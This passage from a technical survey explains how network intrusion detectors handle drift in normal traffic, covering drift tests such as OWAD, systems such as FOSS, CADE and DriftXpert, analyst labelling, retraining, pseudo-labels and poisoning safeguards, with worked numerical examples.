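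If that is too low, the team can send some alarms to an automatic check instead of an analyst. Barbero and colleagues suggest this for fake-account detection, where the owner of a doubtful account could solve a simple puzzle at the next login. A company could ask an employee to repeat the second login step after an unusual remote session. This would not help with a backup server that has no user to ask.

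The team can also monitor fewer machines. If the servers that hold customer data handle 200,000 flows a day, the same allowance of 1,000 flagged flows permits a false positive rate of 0.5%. If the scores have the same distributions on those servers, the detector would catch 92% of their attack flows, but it would no longer cover the rest of the network.

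## Testing whether normal traffic has drifted

Benign drift can multiply false alarms, but a single flow can't reveal it, so drift tests compare batches of traffic. If the threshold flags 1% of benign flows, one alarm in the next 100 flows is ordinary. But 300 alarms in the next 10,000, where the operator should expect about 100, are strong evidence that something has changed.

### Comparing two batches

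A typical drift test has four steps:

1. Keep a reference batch of flows that analysts accept as benign, and record their novelty scores.
2. Score a new batch with the same detector.
3. Calculate one number for the difference between the two sets of scores.
4. Work out how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large.

A simple choice for the third step is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

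D = max_s |F_ref(s) − F_new(s)|,

where F(s) is the share of a batch that scores s or less. If 90% of the reference flows score 2 or less and only 70% of the new flows do, D is at least 0.2.

Scores are easier to compare than features. Dividing each of 20 features into five ranges gives about 95 trillion combinations, far more than any batch could fill, whereas a single score needs only five ranges. But a test on scores misses any change in the traffic that leaves the scores as they were.

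The reference batch should also come from the same part of the week as the new one. Otherwise, the usual rise in traffic from Sunday to Monday will look like drift.

### How OWAD tests for drift

OWAD, the system from Han and colleagues, follows these steps with one addition: it first calibrates the scores. An anomaly detector's raw outputs often crowd into a narrow range, such as 0.9 to 1.0, so five equal bins between 0 and 1 would put nearly every flow in the same bin. OWAD replaces each score s with its position among the benign reference scores:

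C(s) = share of benign reference scores that are s or less.

In an example from Han and colleagues, calibration changes outputs of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. OWAD fits a curve that never decreases to these values, so the flows stay in the same order. Calibration requires no examples of attacks. For a novelty score, the calibrated value C(s) is roughly one minus the conformal p-value.

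At the usual cutoff of 0.05, Han and colleagues' test detected a shift in network traffic from Kyoto University only when it used calibrated scores. The p-value was 0.13 with raw scores and rounded to zero with calibrated ones.

OWAD then sorts the calibrated scores of each batch into a histogram with five bins. The reference batch has about 20% of its flows in each bin, because calibration spreads its scores evenly. Han and colleagues got stable results with anything from 4 to 30 bins. With fewer than 4, the test could measure a shift wrongly, and with more than 30 it became sensitive to trivial changes.

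To compare the histograms, OWAD uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ_k P_k log(P_k / Q_k),

where P_k and Q_k are the shares of the reference batch and the new batch in bin k. Identical histograms have a divergence of 0. If the new batch has 10%, 10%, 20%, 20% and 40% of its flows in the five bins, the divergence is 0.139.

### A small permutation test

Whether a divergence of 0.139 is large depends on how much two batches differ by chance. A permutation test estimates this by randomly shuffling flows between the reference batch and the new one. If the traffic hasn't changed, the flows are interchangeable, so the shuffled batches should often have a similar divergence.

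Suppose each batch has ten flows, and a histogram with two bins separates calibrated scores below 0.5 from the rest. The reference batch has five low scores and the new batch has one, which gives a divergence of 0.511. The test pools all 20 flows, six of which have low scores, and deals them at random into two groups of ten:

| Low scores in first and second group | Divergence | Share of all possible deals |
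|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 0 | 37.15% |
| 4 and 2 | 0.105 | 24.38% |
| 2 and 4 | 0.092 | 24.38% |
| 5 and 1 (the real batches) | 0.511 | 6.50% |
| 1 and 5 | 0.368 | 6.50% |
| 6 and 0 | infinite | 0.54% |
| 0 and 6 | 0.916 | 0.54% |

The p-value is the share of deals with a divergence of at least 0.511, which is 6.50% + 0.54% + 0.54%, or about 7.6%. This is above 5%, so the test does not detect a shift. With 20 flows in each batch and the same proportions, the p-value would be 0.75% and the test would detect a shift.

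Large batches have too many possible deals to count, so OWAD tries 1,000 random ones and calculates

p = (1 + number of shuffles with at least the observed divergence) / 1,001.

The test reports a shift if p is below 0.05. Even without drift, about one test in 20 will give a p-value below that cutoff, so an operator who tests 20 devices every week should expect roughly one false report a week.

Very large batches, unlike very small ones, can make a test flag changes that few operators would care about. With 10 million flows in each batch, moving 0.1% of flows from one bin to another would almost always give a p-value below 0.05. The operator should therefore look at the size of the divergence as well as the p-value.

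Shuffling individual flows also treats them as independent. If one backup produces 500 similar flows, the test counts them as 500 separate pieces of evidence. Shuffling whole hours or whole machines would give a more accurate p-value.

### Eighteen weeks on a power grid

Han and colleagues tried OWAD on the control system of a large electricity company in China, from October 2021 to February 2022. The data were logs from more than 20 devices instead of network flows. The detector, DeepLog, predicts the next log entry and raises an alarm when the actual entry was an unlikely one. Analysts checked the alarms, and Han and colleagues published the weekly number of false ones for three representative devices:

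| Device | Week 1 | Week 9 | Week 18, no update | Week 18, after an update in week 9 | p-values, weeks 9 and 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 25 | 79 | no update needed | 0.999 and 0.257 |
| B | 45 | 1,027 | 1,678 | 154 | 0.000 and 0.000 |
| C | 68 | 3,071 | 3,103 | 98 | 0.000 and 0.000 |

The test found shifts on devices B and C, where false alarms had multiplied, and none on device A. Device B's traffic had drifted gradually as its number of users and its use of file transfers changed. Device C's had changed suddenly at about week 9, when a system update and reboot altered the order in which its services started. With the updated detector, device B had 91% fewer false alarms in week 18 than it would have had without the update, but still more than three times as many as in week 1.

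These results are good, but the company had no record of real attacks, so the trial could measure only false alarms and not whether updated detectors missed more intrusions. The drift test also gave no significant p-value for device A, whose false alarms rose more than fivefold. Alarms come from the most extreme scores, while the test's five bins cover the whole distribution, so alarms can multiply without changing the histogram much. An operator should track the number of alarms alongside the drift test.

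False alarms can also build up during the nine weeks between tests. Han and colleagues recommend extra tests at suspicious times, such as after a system update.

### A positive result only means that traffic has changed

OWAD's reference batch contains only benign data, but its new batch may include attacks. As in the earlier example of two identical worlds, the histogram can't show whether attacks or drifting normal traffic caused a new cluster. OWAD relies on analysts to distinguish them by labeling a selection of the new data before the detector learns from it.

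*Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026) distinguishes local from global drift, and describes a new attack as global drift because the attack changes which labels go with given inputs. But its drift detector has no labels and uses two measures of how embeddings cluster. These can show that traffic has shifted, but not that its correct label has changed.

A positive result doesn't necessarily mean the detector has become worse. In login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Han and colleagues found that most of the drift was in the middle of the score range. Few of those scores were near the alarm threshold, so the drift had little effect on detection.

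### A rare attack hardly moves a batch

A negative result doesn't prove that the network is free of attacks. If the company has 10 million flows a day and all 100 hostile ones fall in the top bin of a five-bin histogram, that bin's share rises from 20% to 20.0008%. The bin's count normally varies by about 1,265 flows from day to day through chance alone, so an extra 100 flows make no visible difference. The attack adds about 0.0000000002 to the KL divergence, while two batches of this size from unchanged traffic typically differ by 0.0000004, or 2,000 times as much.

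A narrower bin at the top would help. One covering the highest 0.01% of benign scores would normally hold 1,000 flows, with a standard deviation of about 32. In the previous section's example, a detector with that threshold caught 61% of attack flows. An extra 61 flows would be just under two standard deviations, which is suggestive but far from conclusive.

Smaller batches help more. Suppose the operator tests each of the 5,000 machines separately, and one machine has 25 hostile flows among its 2,000. The bin for the highest 1% of scores would then hold about 45 of that machine's flows instead of the expected 20. If flows were independent, a count that high would occur by chance only about once in a million tests. The operator would need a strict cutoff, because 5,000 tests at the usual 5% level would give 250 false reports a day. Used this way, the drift test is a count of alarms per machine,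 much like the earlier rule that opened an incident after 12 alarms.

A drift test on the whole network is useful for maintaining the detector and for noticing floods and other attacks that produce a large share of traffic. To distinguish those attacks from harmless drift, a system needs an extra assumption or evidence from outside the batch being tested.

### Asking the owner for samples

The most direct evidence that normal traffic has drifted comes from whoever runs the service. *FOSS* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) assumes that when a server's business changes, its owner can supply samples of the new legitimate traffic. Because the owner has vouched for these samples, the detector doesn't have to work out whether they are harmless.

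The FOSS system uses 200 trees similar to those of an isolation forest. A tree treats a flow as unknown if a few cuts isolate it and it lies at least as far from the centre of its branch as any training flow there. The trees then vote on whether the flow is unknown. When the owner supplies new samples, FOSS runs them through the existing trees and adds branches where they land, so it doesn't have to retrain from scratch. It also removes benign branches that no traffic has reached for some time.

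Removing branches stops attackers from hiding in traffic that used to be normal, which most drift methods still allow. In a trial at an internet service provider, FOSS dropped its branches for SSL 3.0, an outdated encryption protocol, in May 2020. Zhao and colleagues credit this with helping FOSS detect floods of encrypted connections that December.

FOSS was also tested in a seven-stage simulation in which new attacks appeared, the owner introduced new applications, and the old ones later disappeared. Accuracy generally stayed above 92%, and each update took 17 to 75 seconds, compared with 296 seconds for the original training. But FOSS received the new benign traffic as labelled samples. The simulation therefore shows that FOSS can learn from samples the owner provides, but gives no evidence that it can recognise new benign traffic without them.

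The samples could also contain attacks. When Zhao and colleagues mixed random attack flows into the benign training data, performance fell by up to about 14%, with the largest drop at 20% contamination and no known attacks to learn from. An intruder would probably do more damage, because the contamination would consist of the attack they planned to use. Average performance might fall only slightly even if FOSS no longer detected that type of attack at all.

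In the trial at the service provider, Zhao and colleagues also assumed that normal traffic repeats from week to week. They trained eight models, each on a different week, and raised an alarm only when all eight classified a flow as abnormal. During one large attack, 93 of 2,956,238 alarms were false. But nearly any alarm is likely to be correct during an attack that large, so precision could be far lower on a quiet day. A new application that appeared after the eighth week could also look abnormal to all eight models.

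### Assuming that attacks are rare

De Paola, Drago and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Zero-Day Attacks under Concept Drift*, try to do without an owner or an analyst. Their system keeps a collection of autoencoders, each trained on an earlier batch of traffic, and tests for drift twice:

1. Compare each feature in the two most recent batches, using a version of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.
2. If any feature has drifted, score the new batch with every stored autoencoder. Compare its reconstruction errors with those from the batch on which that autoencoder trained.
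3. If the errors match for one of the autoencoders, use that one. Otherwise train a new autoencoder on the new batch.

Old models are worth keeping because traffic patterns often return, for example when staff alternate between home and office. The second test also corrects the first test's false positives, which can be common. With 20 independent features and a 1% false positive rate for each, at least one feature would appear to drift in about 18% of comparisons even if none had.

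The system has no labels, so when it trains a new autoencoder it assumes that attacks are too rare in the batch to matter. De Paola and colleagues tested it on IoT-23, a collection of traffic from household devices and malware. They compared it with an autoencoder that never changed and with a system that retrained after every reported drift:

| System | Benign flows flagged | Attack flows missed | Accuracy |
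|---|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 23.4% | fewer than either system below | 76.7% |
| Retrained after every drift report | 8% | 27% | 92.3% |
| Stored models reused where possible | 7% | 15% | 92.7% |

Updating removed more than two thirds of the false alarms, but it also made the detector miss more attacks. De Paola and colleagues attribute this to needless retraining after false drift reports, and reusing stored models did limit the increase in missed attacks. The accuracy figures barely reflect the missed attacks because they depend almost entirely on benign traffic. They are consistent with the other two columns only if attacks were about 1% of the test traffic or less, so the assumption that attacks are rare seems to have held on average.

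It can still fail for a single batch. The system raises an alarm when a flow's reconstruction error exceeds the mean error in the training batch plus two standard deviations. Suppose benign errors have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and every attack flow has an error of 5:

| Attack flows in the training batch | Alarm threshold | Attack flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.40 | Yes |
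| 1% | 1.93 | Yes |
| 10% | 3.83 | Yes |
| 20% | 5.02 | No |

De Paola and colleagues used batches of 150 to 500 flows, so 20% of a batch is at most 100 flows, which a SYN flood could supply in less than a second. The flood would look like drift, so the system would train a new autoencoder on it and then classify the attack as normal traffic. In practice the limit is probably below 20%, because an autoencoder also learns to reconstruct any attacks in its training batch. Larger batches or a delay before retraining would help against a short flood, but not against one that lasted all day.

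### Looking inside the detector

An operator might be able to explain a shift by asking which features caused it. Nugraha and Bauschert (2026), in *E2D2*, monitor the reasons for an autoencoder's scores as well as the scores themselves. For each flow, E2D2 estimates how much each feature contributed to the reconstruction error. It then takes the median contribution of each feature over a window of 500 flows and compares it with a benign reference:

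z = (current median − reference median) / usual variation in the reference.

If the packet rate's median contribution is normally 0.2, with a usual variation of 0.05, and it rises to 0.5, then z is 6. E2D2 combines the largest z values into one drift score. When the score crosses a threshold, E2D2 lists the few features that account for at least 80% of the shift.

The drift score alone doesn't separate drift from attack. Nugraha and Bauschert simulated both on five datasets, and E2D2's default version flagged 100% of windows with an abrupt benign shift and 93% of windows after an attack began. It also raised alarms in about half the windows before either change. A stricter version of E2D2 reduced false alarms to about 30 per 100 windows, but a simpler method that used only the traffic's features did slightly better overall.

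An administrator therefore has to work out the cause of the drift from the list of features. This depends on the list being right, and the evidence for that is mixed. Nugraha and Bauschert measured the overlap between the listed features and the ones they had changed, as the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one. In the simulation of a gradual infrastructure upgrade, E2D2 listed an average of 1.4 features out of the five that had changed, so the overlap could not exceed 0.28. It reached 0.24, so most of the listed features were right. When the simulated attackers changed their behaviour, E2D2 listed an average of 1.6 features and the overlap was only 0.12.

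They could not score the lists for newly arriving attacks, because real attack flows come with no record of which features changed. They also did not test whether analysts could use the lists to tell an attack from an update. Their simulated attack replaced 30% of the traffic, 30,000 times the share of hostile flows in the example of 100 in 10 million.

### Patterns that an attacker cannot avoid

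*Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (Michel, Khan and colleagues, 2026) looks for features that drift doesn't affect. It argues that an attack's goal determines part of its connection pattern. A port scan has to reach many ports, and a distributed flood has to send traffic from many sources to one target. If benign traffic rarely shows these patterns, a detector can look for them even after packet sizes and timings have changed.

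Their method builds a graph with a node for each address and port pair and an edge for each flow. A flood appears as a star with the target at its centre. An algorithm divides the graph into closely connected groups, and the detector uses properties of these groups as features, such as their size and how much they change between time windows. Michel and colleagues then give every feature a stability score between 0 and 1, based on how far its distribution moves from one period to the next and how far it has moved since the start. They keep the features that are both stable and useful to a classifier.

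To test this, they trained a classifier on two days of labelled traffic from UGR16, a dataset recorded at an internet provider in the summer of 2016, and ran it on the following weeks of traffic without updating it. They measured performance with a correlation between predictions and true labels, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. The average correlation over the whole period was 38% of its starting value with ordinary flow features and 60% with the stable features.

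The stable features clearly lasted longer, but neither classifier stayed reliable. The correlation fell as low as 0.07 with the stable features and 0.03 with the ordinary ones. The two most stable features were a field that requests priority for a packet and the source port, neither of which is a graph feature. Michel and colleagues acknowledge that a feature's distribution can stay the same while its connection with attacks changes. For example, a company's network might see as many wide scans as before, but from its own security team instead of intruders.

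Attackers can also avoid some of the patterns. Scanning 1,000 ports in five minutes makes a large star, but testing one port every 30 minutes puts at most one connection in each of Michel and colleagues' 5- or 20-minute time windows. The slow scan takes three weeks, which a patient attacker may accept. An intruder with a stolen password may need only one ordinary connection.

Harmless activity can look like an attack. In the Los Alamos records, one user logged in to 45 destinations in the first week, 362 in the third and 42 in the fifth. Han and colleagues describe this as normal behaviour, but in a graph, the user's connections would form a star that grew eightfold and then shrank, much as it might if an intruder were exploring the network.

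### Signs of drift and signs of attack

When a drift test is positive, the signs in the table can help the operator judge which explanation is more likely, especially when they come from different sources, such as a service owner and a host's own records. The speed of the change is a poor guide, because Device C on the power grid changed abruptly after a mere reboot, while a careful intruder may increase activity slowly over months.

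| Sign | Points to | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The change began with a planned update or reboot | Drift | An attacker may have tampered with the update, or chosen that moment to avoid notice. |
| The service's owner supplies samples that match the new traffic | Drift | The samples may include attack flows that the owner hasn't noticed. |
| The same pattern has appeared before and gone away | Drift | Malware can also work to a schedule, and the earlier occurrence may have been an undetected attack. |
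| Features have shifted but the detector's scores have not | Drift that needs no update | An autoencoder can reconstruct some attacks well, so their scores stay low too. |
| Scores have shifted a little on most machines | Drift | Malware that spreads quickly can affect most machines within minutes. |
| Extreme scores have increased on a few machines | Attack | A new backup program on those machines would do the same. |
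| One machine suddenly contacts many ports or other machines | Attack | It may belong to an administrator or the security team, and a slow scan would not show this sign. |
| Many sources suddenly contact one server | Attack | Students may be registering for courses, or customers responding to a sale. |
| The features behind the shift are ones that known attacks also change | Attack | The list of features may be wrong, and harmless software can change the same ones. |

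## Labelling the flagged traffic and updating the detector

When harmless traffic changes, the detector has to learn the new patterns without learning to treat attacks as normal. Analysts can prevent this by labelling new flows, but they have time to label only a small share. How well the update works therefore depends heavily on which flows they label and how the detector trains on them.

### How CADE finds unfamiliar flows

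Yang, Guo and colleagues, in *CADE* (2021), use the labels of known classes to learn which differences between flows matter. They train an autoencoder with the loss

average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × average over pairs of [(1 − y) d² + y max(0, m − d)²].

The first part is the usual reconstruction error. In the second part, d is the distance between the embeddings of two flows, y is 0 if the flows belong to the same class and 1 if they don't, and m is a margin. With m = 10, two port scans 2 units apart add 2² = 4 to the loss, so training pulls them together. A port scan and a web visit 7 units apart add (10 − 7)² = 9, so training pushes them apart until the distance reaches 10.

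After training, CADE finds the centre of each class. For a new flow at distance d_i from the centre of class i, it calculates

A_i = |d_i − median distance in class i| / MAD_i,

where MAD_i, the median absolute deviation, measures how much distances in that class usually vary. CADE flags the flow if A_i is above 3.5 for every class.

Suppose port scans usually lie 1 unit from their centre, with a MAD of 0.2, and benign flows usually lie 3 units from theirs, with a MAD of 1. A flow 2 units from the port-scan centre and 8 from the benign centre scores 5 for both classes, so CADE flags it. If it were 6 units from the benign centre instead, it would score only 3 for that class, and CADE would not flag it. Analysts start with the flagged flows that are farthest from their nearest centre.

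Yang and colleagues tested CADE on benign traffic and three attacks from IDS2018, leaving out each attack in turn. On average, CADE found 93% of the unseen attack's flows with a precision of 98%. A plain autoencoder found 99%, but with a precision of 61%. Transcend found 67% on average, with a standard deviation of 47 points, as would happen if it found everything in two tests and nothing in the third.

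CADE is unlikely to reach 98% precision on a real network. The unseen attack probably made up more than a quarter of each test set, and all the benign flows came from one day, so there was little benign drift for CADE to flag by mistake.

A security company also let Yang and colleagues test CADE on 20,613 Windows malware samples. With ten families in training, CADE detected 153 of 160 unseen families, with an F-measure of 0.95. With 15 families in training, the F-measure fell to 0.87, mainly because new variants of known families had drifted farther from their families' centres than some unseen families. The test counted those variants as false alarms, although an analyst may well want to see them.

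### Explaining what makes a flow unfamiliar

An analyst can judge a flagged flow faster if the detector lists the features that make it unusual. To find these features, CADE picks the class centre nearest the flagged flow and the training flow closest to that centre. It then searches for the smallest set of feature values that, when copied from the training flow into the flagged flow, brings the flagged flow's embedding close to the centre.

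This worked very well on FakeDoc, a family of Android malware, where changing an average of 45 of the 1,340 features moved 97.64% of the samples back inside the boundary of a known class. In the example Yang and colleagues examined, many of the listed features concerned reading and sending text messages, which fits a program that signs its victims up to paid text services.

The result on network traffic was weaker. For infiltration flows from IDS2018, changing about 16 of 83 features reduced the average distance to the nearest centre by 80%, but only 1.41% of the flows crossed the boundary. The listed features therefore account for much of what makes these flows unusual, but an analyst shouldn't assume that normal values for those features would make a flow normal.

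### Choosing which flows to label

Active learning uses the model to choose which samples people label. A common rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the samples whose scores are closest to the alarm threshold.

Labelling a few well-chosen samples can greatly improve a detector. In one test, Yang and colleagues trained a malware classifier on older Android apps, and its F-measure on newer ones was 0.70. Adding labels for 150 apps chosen by CADE, less than 2% of those available, raised the F-measure to 0.92. Adding labels for up to 250 apps chosen by Transcend never raised it above 0.76.

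In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2023), Chen, Ding and Wagner also choose which apps to label by their similarity to earlier ones. Without updates, their classifier's F-measure fell from 0.99 to 0.76 in six months. Compared with the best earlier active-learning method, theirs reduced missed malware from 14% to 9% and false alarms from 0.86% to 0.48%. Labels for network traffic may be harder to get. In *Generative Active Adaptation for Drifting and Imbalanced Network Intrusion Detection* (2025), Gupta, Liu and colleagues point out that labelling rare and changing attacks is especially laborious.

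Han and colleagues argue that the strangest samples can be a poor guide to a changed distribution, because they may not cover all of it. OWAD, whose drift test compares histograms of calibrated scores, instead looks for the few new samples that account for the difference between the histograms. It gives each old and new sample a weight between 0 and 1, and minimises

mismatch + λ₁ × labelling cost + λ₂ × indecision.

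The mismatch is the KL divergence between the new histogram and one rebuilt from the selected samples. The labelling term rises when OWAD drops an old sample, which analysts have already checked, or selects a new one. The last term should push every weight towards 0 or 1, but the printed formula has the opposite sign and would push them towards 0.5.

Suppose the old batch has 100 flows, with 20 in each of five bins, and the new batch has 10, 10, 20, 20 and 40 in the same bins. The smallest change that makes the old bin counts match the new ones is to drop 10 old flows from each of the first two bins and add 20 new flows to the last, which keeps 80 old flows. Analysts label those 20 new flows instead of all 100. They remove any attacks, and the rest become training data.

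OWAD also selects every new sample whose score falls outside the old range, so an attack with extreme scores should reach an analyst. But if an attack's scores are ordinary and fall in a bin that hasn't grown, analysts may not label any of it.

The labelling budget varied widely between tasks. Han and colleagues judged that labelling 10% of the new samples, or 5,000 flows once a year, was enough for the Kyoto University traffic. Login records from Los Alamos needed 5% and logs from a supercomputer needed 30%, but so many of the supercomputer logs were identical that analysts would have had fewer than 1,000 to label for the first update.

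In the power-grid trial, an operator labelled and explained about 200 logs for one device in half an hour, or nine seconds each. At that speed, 5,000 flows would take about 12 hours, compared with 500 hours at the six minutes per alarm assumed earlier.

### Retraining and forgetting

The simplest update is full retraining on the old and new data together. This needs more storage and time as the data accumulate, and patterns that are no longer valid stay in the training set. Incremental training needs less of both because it starts from the current model and trains only on new samples, but the model may lose what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

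*Navigating the Latent Manifold* reports an extreme example on CICIDS-2018 traffic. After ordinary incremental training, a classifier caught 99.93% of the recent attacks but only 0.01% of the old ones.

OWAD tries to prevent forgetting by making some parameters expensive to change. It trains the updated model with the loss

L′ = L + λ₃ Σ_i Ω_i (θ*_i − θ_i)²,

where L is the detector's usual loss, θ_i is a parameter before the update and θ*_i is the same parameter afterwards. The importance Ω_i is

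Ω_i = average over old samples of m × (∂l/∂θ_i)².

Here l is the squared size of the model's output, so the derivative measures how strongly that output depends on the parameter. The weight m comes from the selection step, so samples that no longer represent normal traffic contribute little. With λ₃ = 1, moving a parameter by 0.5 adds a penalty of 1.0 if its importance is 4, but only 0.025 if its importance is 0.1.

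Han and colleagues compared OWAD with other methods on the supercomputer logs. Each method could label up to 30% of the new data and updated the detector once, before the first test. UNLEARN is an earlier method that also protects important parameters but treats all old samples as equally valid. The table gives false alarms, then missed anomalies:

| Method | First test | Second test | Third test |
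|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 2,404 / 135 | 903 / 34 | 6,585 / 39 |
| Full retraining | 2,238 / 233 | 933 / 32 | 6,213 / 28 |
| UNLEARN | 3,350 / 105 | 1,293 / 27 | 7,369 / 26 |
| Transcendent, adapted | 1,508 / 552 | 849 / 197 | 3,237 / 106 |
| OWAD | 1,491 / 120 | 701 / 34 | 2,519 / 35 |

OWAD removed between 22% and 62% of the false alarms without much change in the number of missed anomalies. Transcendent also removed many false alarms but missed far more anomalies. Updating early also helped. OWAD's F-measure at the third test was about 0.65 when the update was made at the time of the first test, but below 0.45 when it was made at the time of the second.

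The weighted penalty seems to account for only a small part of this gain, since the F-measure fell by about 2% when Han and colleagues removed it. An engineer could therefore start with OWAD's sample selection and ordinary incremental training, then add the penalty if tests show forgetting.

### Updating without stored traffic

Some organisations cannot keep old traffic, because of its volume or because it contains private information. DriftXpert, the system in *Navigating the Latent Manifold*, updates a classifier using only recent flows. It freezes the first layer and trains the rest so that embeddings stay close to those from the old model. It also averages the new weights with the old ones:

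W = β W_old + (1 − β) W_new, with β around 0.5.

On the CICIDS-2018 traffic, the updated classifier still caught 85% of old attacks. Freezing the first layer or keeping the embeddings close preserved almost none of this ability when used alone, but using both preserved nearly all of it. Averaging the weights made no difference in that test.

DriftXpert detects drift without labels but needs true labels to update. In a trial at a large enterprise, it flagged 1,357 of 42,875 sampled flows (3.2%) as drifted, and only those would need labels. On public datasets, however, it correctly separated drifted from unchanged flows only about 80% of the time.

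The enterprise results also show what an update can cost:

| Classifier | Old benign traffic flagged | Old attacks caught | New benign traffic flagged | New attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on old traffic, no update | 3.3% | 95.0% | 1.6% | 89.1% |
| Trained on new traffic only | 29.1% | 83.9% | 0.8% | 96.4% |
| Updated by DriftXpert | 19.9% | 96.1% | 0.8% | 98.1% |
| Updated by OWAD | 9.5% | 10.6% | 6.9% | 5.6% |

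DriftXpert caught more new attacks and halved the false alarms on new traffic, but it flagged six times as much of the old benign traffic as the original classifier did. If an old pattern returned, for example because staff came back to the office, about one harmless flow in five could raise an alarm.

OWAD did very badly in this comparison. It was designed for detectors trained only on benign traffic, whereas DriftXpert updates a classifier that also learns from attacks, so the result may depend on how the researchers adapted OWAD. It still suggests that engineers should test an update method on the kind of detector they plan to use before relying on it.

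### Letting the model label its own data

Analysts can't always keep up even with a selected sample. *CITADEL*, a paper on an Android malware detector with the same name as the jamming detector described earlier, cites nearly 300,000 new malware samples a month. One response is to train the model on its own predicted labels, called pseudo-labels.

In *Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection*, Mousavipour, Dimanchev and Ghaderi (2025) start with an autoencoder trained on labelled benign and attack flows. They average the benign embeddings and measure how similar each training flow's embedding is to that average. They then fit one bell curve to the benign similarities and another to the attack similarities. A new flow gets the label of whichever curve is higher at its similarity to the benign average.

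Suppose benign similarities have a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and attack similarities have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2. At a similarity of 0.80, the benign curve has a height of 1.08 and the attack curve 0.09, so the rule labels the flow "benign". At 0.75, the heights are 0.09 and 0.16, so the rule labels it "attack". The rule would therefore mislabel both new backup software at 0.75 and a new attack at 0.80. It cannot leave a doubtful flow unlabelled.

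The system makes this comparison once with the encoder's embeddings and once with the decoder's, and uses whichever set separates the two training classes better. To limit forgetting, it trains a copy of the model to preserve the similarities the old model had learned between pairs of flows.

Mousavipour and colleagues update their detector without manual labels and report F-measures up to 11.72% higher than OWAD's. They tested it on Kyoto University traffic up to seven years newer than the original training data, and on a shift from CICIDS2017 to a 2019 dataset of flooding attacks.

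There are several reasons to be cautious about that figure. The system's initial training included labelled attacks, whereas OWAD learns from benign data alone. In the 2019 dataset, 98% of the benign flows were synthetic, and the researchers appear to have generated them before splitting the data into training and test sets, so test flows could closely resemble training flows. They also kept addresses and timestamps as features in both CIC datasets, which could let a model recognise the attacking machines or the hours of the attacks.

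Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025), in *ADAPT*, provide a more informative test, on malware, because they compare pseudo-labels with true ones. Their method leaves doubtful samples unlabelled. It uses separate confidence thresholds for malware and harmless files, and moves each threshold towards the model's average confidence in that class. The table gives the F-measure, as a percentage, for a classifier made of decision trees:

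| Test data | Never updated | Updated with pseudo-labels | Updated with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android apps, 2020–2021 | 44.9 | 57.1 | 68.3 |
| Android apps, 2013–2018 | 66.5 | 73.2 | 85.5 |
| Windows programs, 2020 | 99.2 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Windows programs, 2018 | 92.3 | 93.5 | 93.1 |
| PDF files, 2012 | 97.9 | 98.6 | 99.2 |

On the Android apps, where drift was worst, pseudo-labels provided about half the benefit of true labels in one dataset and about a third in the other. They are useful while a team waits for analysts' labels. But Alam and colleagues designed the method for malware that changes more than harmless files do, and they assume that drift is gradual. On a network, benign traffic may change more than known attacks, and a new attack can appear suddenly.

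Other pseudo-labelling methods had mixed results in the same tests. One scored 75.3 on the 2013–2018 Android apps, slightly above the 73.2 in the table, but another flagged an average of 91.8% of the harmless Windows programs from 2018, compared with less than 6% for classifiers that were never updated. The likely cause of such failures is self-poisoning, in which the model trains on its own mistakes and becomes more confident in them. *LFreeDA* (2025) warns that these errors spread quickly when drift is severe.

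### How one wrong cluster weakens later detection

Suppose a detector gives each flow a single number and labels the flow by the nearest cluster centre. Benign traffic has its centre at 0 and password guessing has its centre at 10, so the detector labels every flow above 5 as an attack.

A new password-guessing tool then produces a cluster with its centre at 4 and a standard deviation of 1. About 84% of its flows fall below 5, so the system gives the whole cluster the pseudo-label "benign" and adds its centre to the model. The boundary between benign traffic and password guessing moves to 7, halfway between 4 and 10:

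| Attack | Mean | Standard deviation | Caught before the update | Caught after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new tool | 4 | 1 | 16% | 0.1% |
| A later version of the tool | 6 | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| Known password guessing | 10 | 2 | 99.4% | 93.3% |

The detector now misses most flows from a later version that it would otherwise have caught. If it also learns that version as benign, the boundary moves to 8 and the share of known password guessing it catches falls to 84%. The detector also raises fewer alarms, which could look like an improvement.

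If the system assigned pseudo-labels only to flows within 3 units of a known centre and left the rest unlabelled, 84% of the new tool's flows would stay out of training until an analyst looked at them. This rule would not help with an attack close to the benign centre.

### Slow poisoning

An attacker can also cause such mistakes deliberately. If a detector learns from recent traffic, an intruder may send traffic that is only slightly unusual and make it a little stranger after each update. Each change looks minor, but the detector may eventually accept traffic that its original version would have flagged. An attacker with access to the labels could change them directly.

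*Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) points out that many systems keep a buffer of past examples to prevent forgetting. A corrupted example in that buffer can do lasting damage because it enters every later update.

In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor by changing as little as 0.001% of the training data, which would be 100 flows in a set of 10 million. A backdoor is a hidden pattern that makes a model misclassify an attack. The model performed almost normally on clean traffic, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. The researchers propose comparing a model's behaviour with that of a simpler baseline model.

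Drift tests are a poor substitute for such checks. In *Online AutoML* (2026), no drift alarm coincided with a poisoned sample when the attack changed labels. When the attack added noise to the data, one test produced 24 drift alarms, only one of which coincided with a poisoned sample.

The papers on the update methods described above give little evidence that these methods can withstand deliberate poisoning. CADE assumes clean training labels, Han and colleagues leave attacks on OWAD to future work, and *Navigating the Latent Manifold* excludes deliberate drift from its threat model.

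### Safeguards for each update

The most important safeguard is to have a person confirm that each new cluster is benign before the detector learns it. The analyst should identify the program or service responsible and label a random sample of flows. If 1% of a cluster is hostile, a sample of about 300 flows has a 95% chance of including at least one hostile flow. Labelling that many flows is too much work for every small cluster, so the team could reserve samples of this size for clusters that involve important servers.

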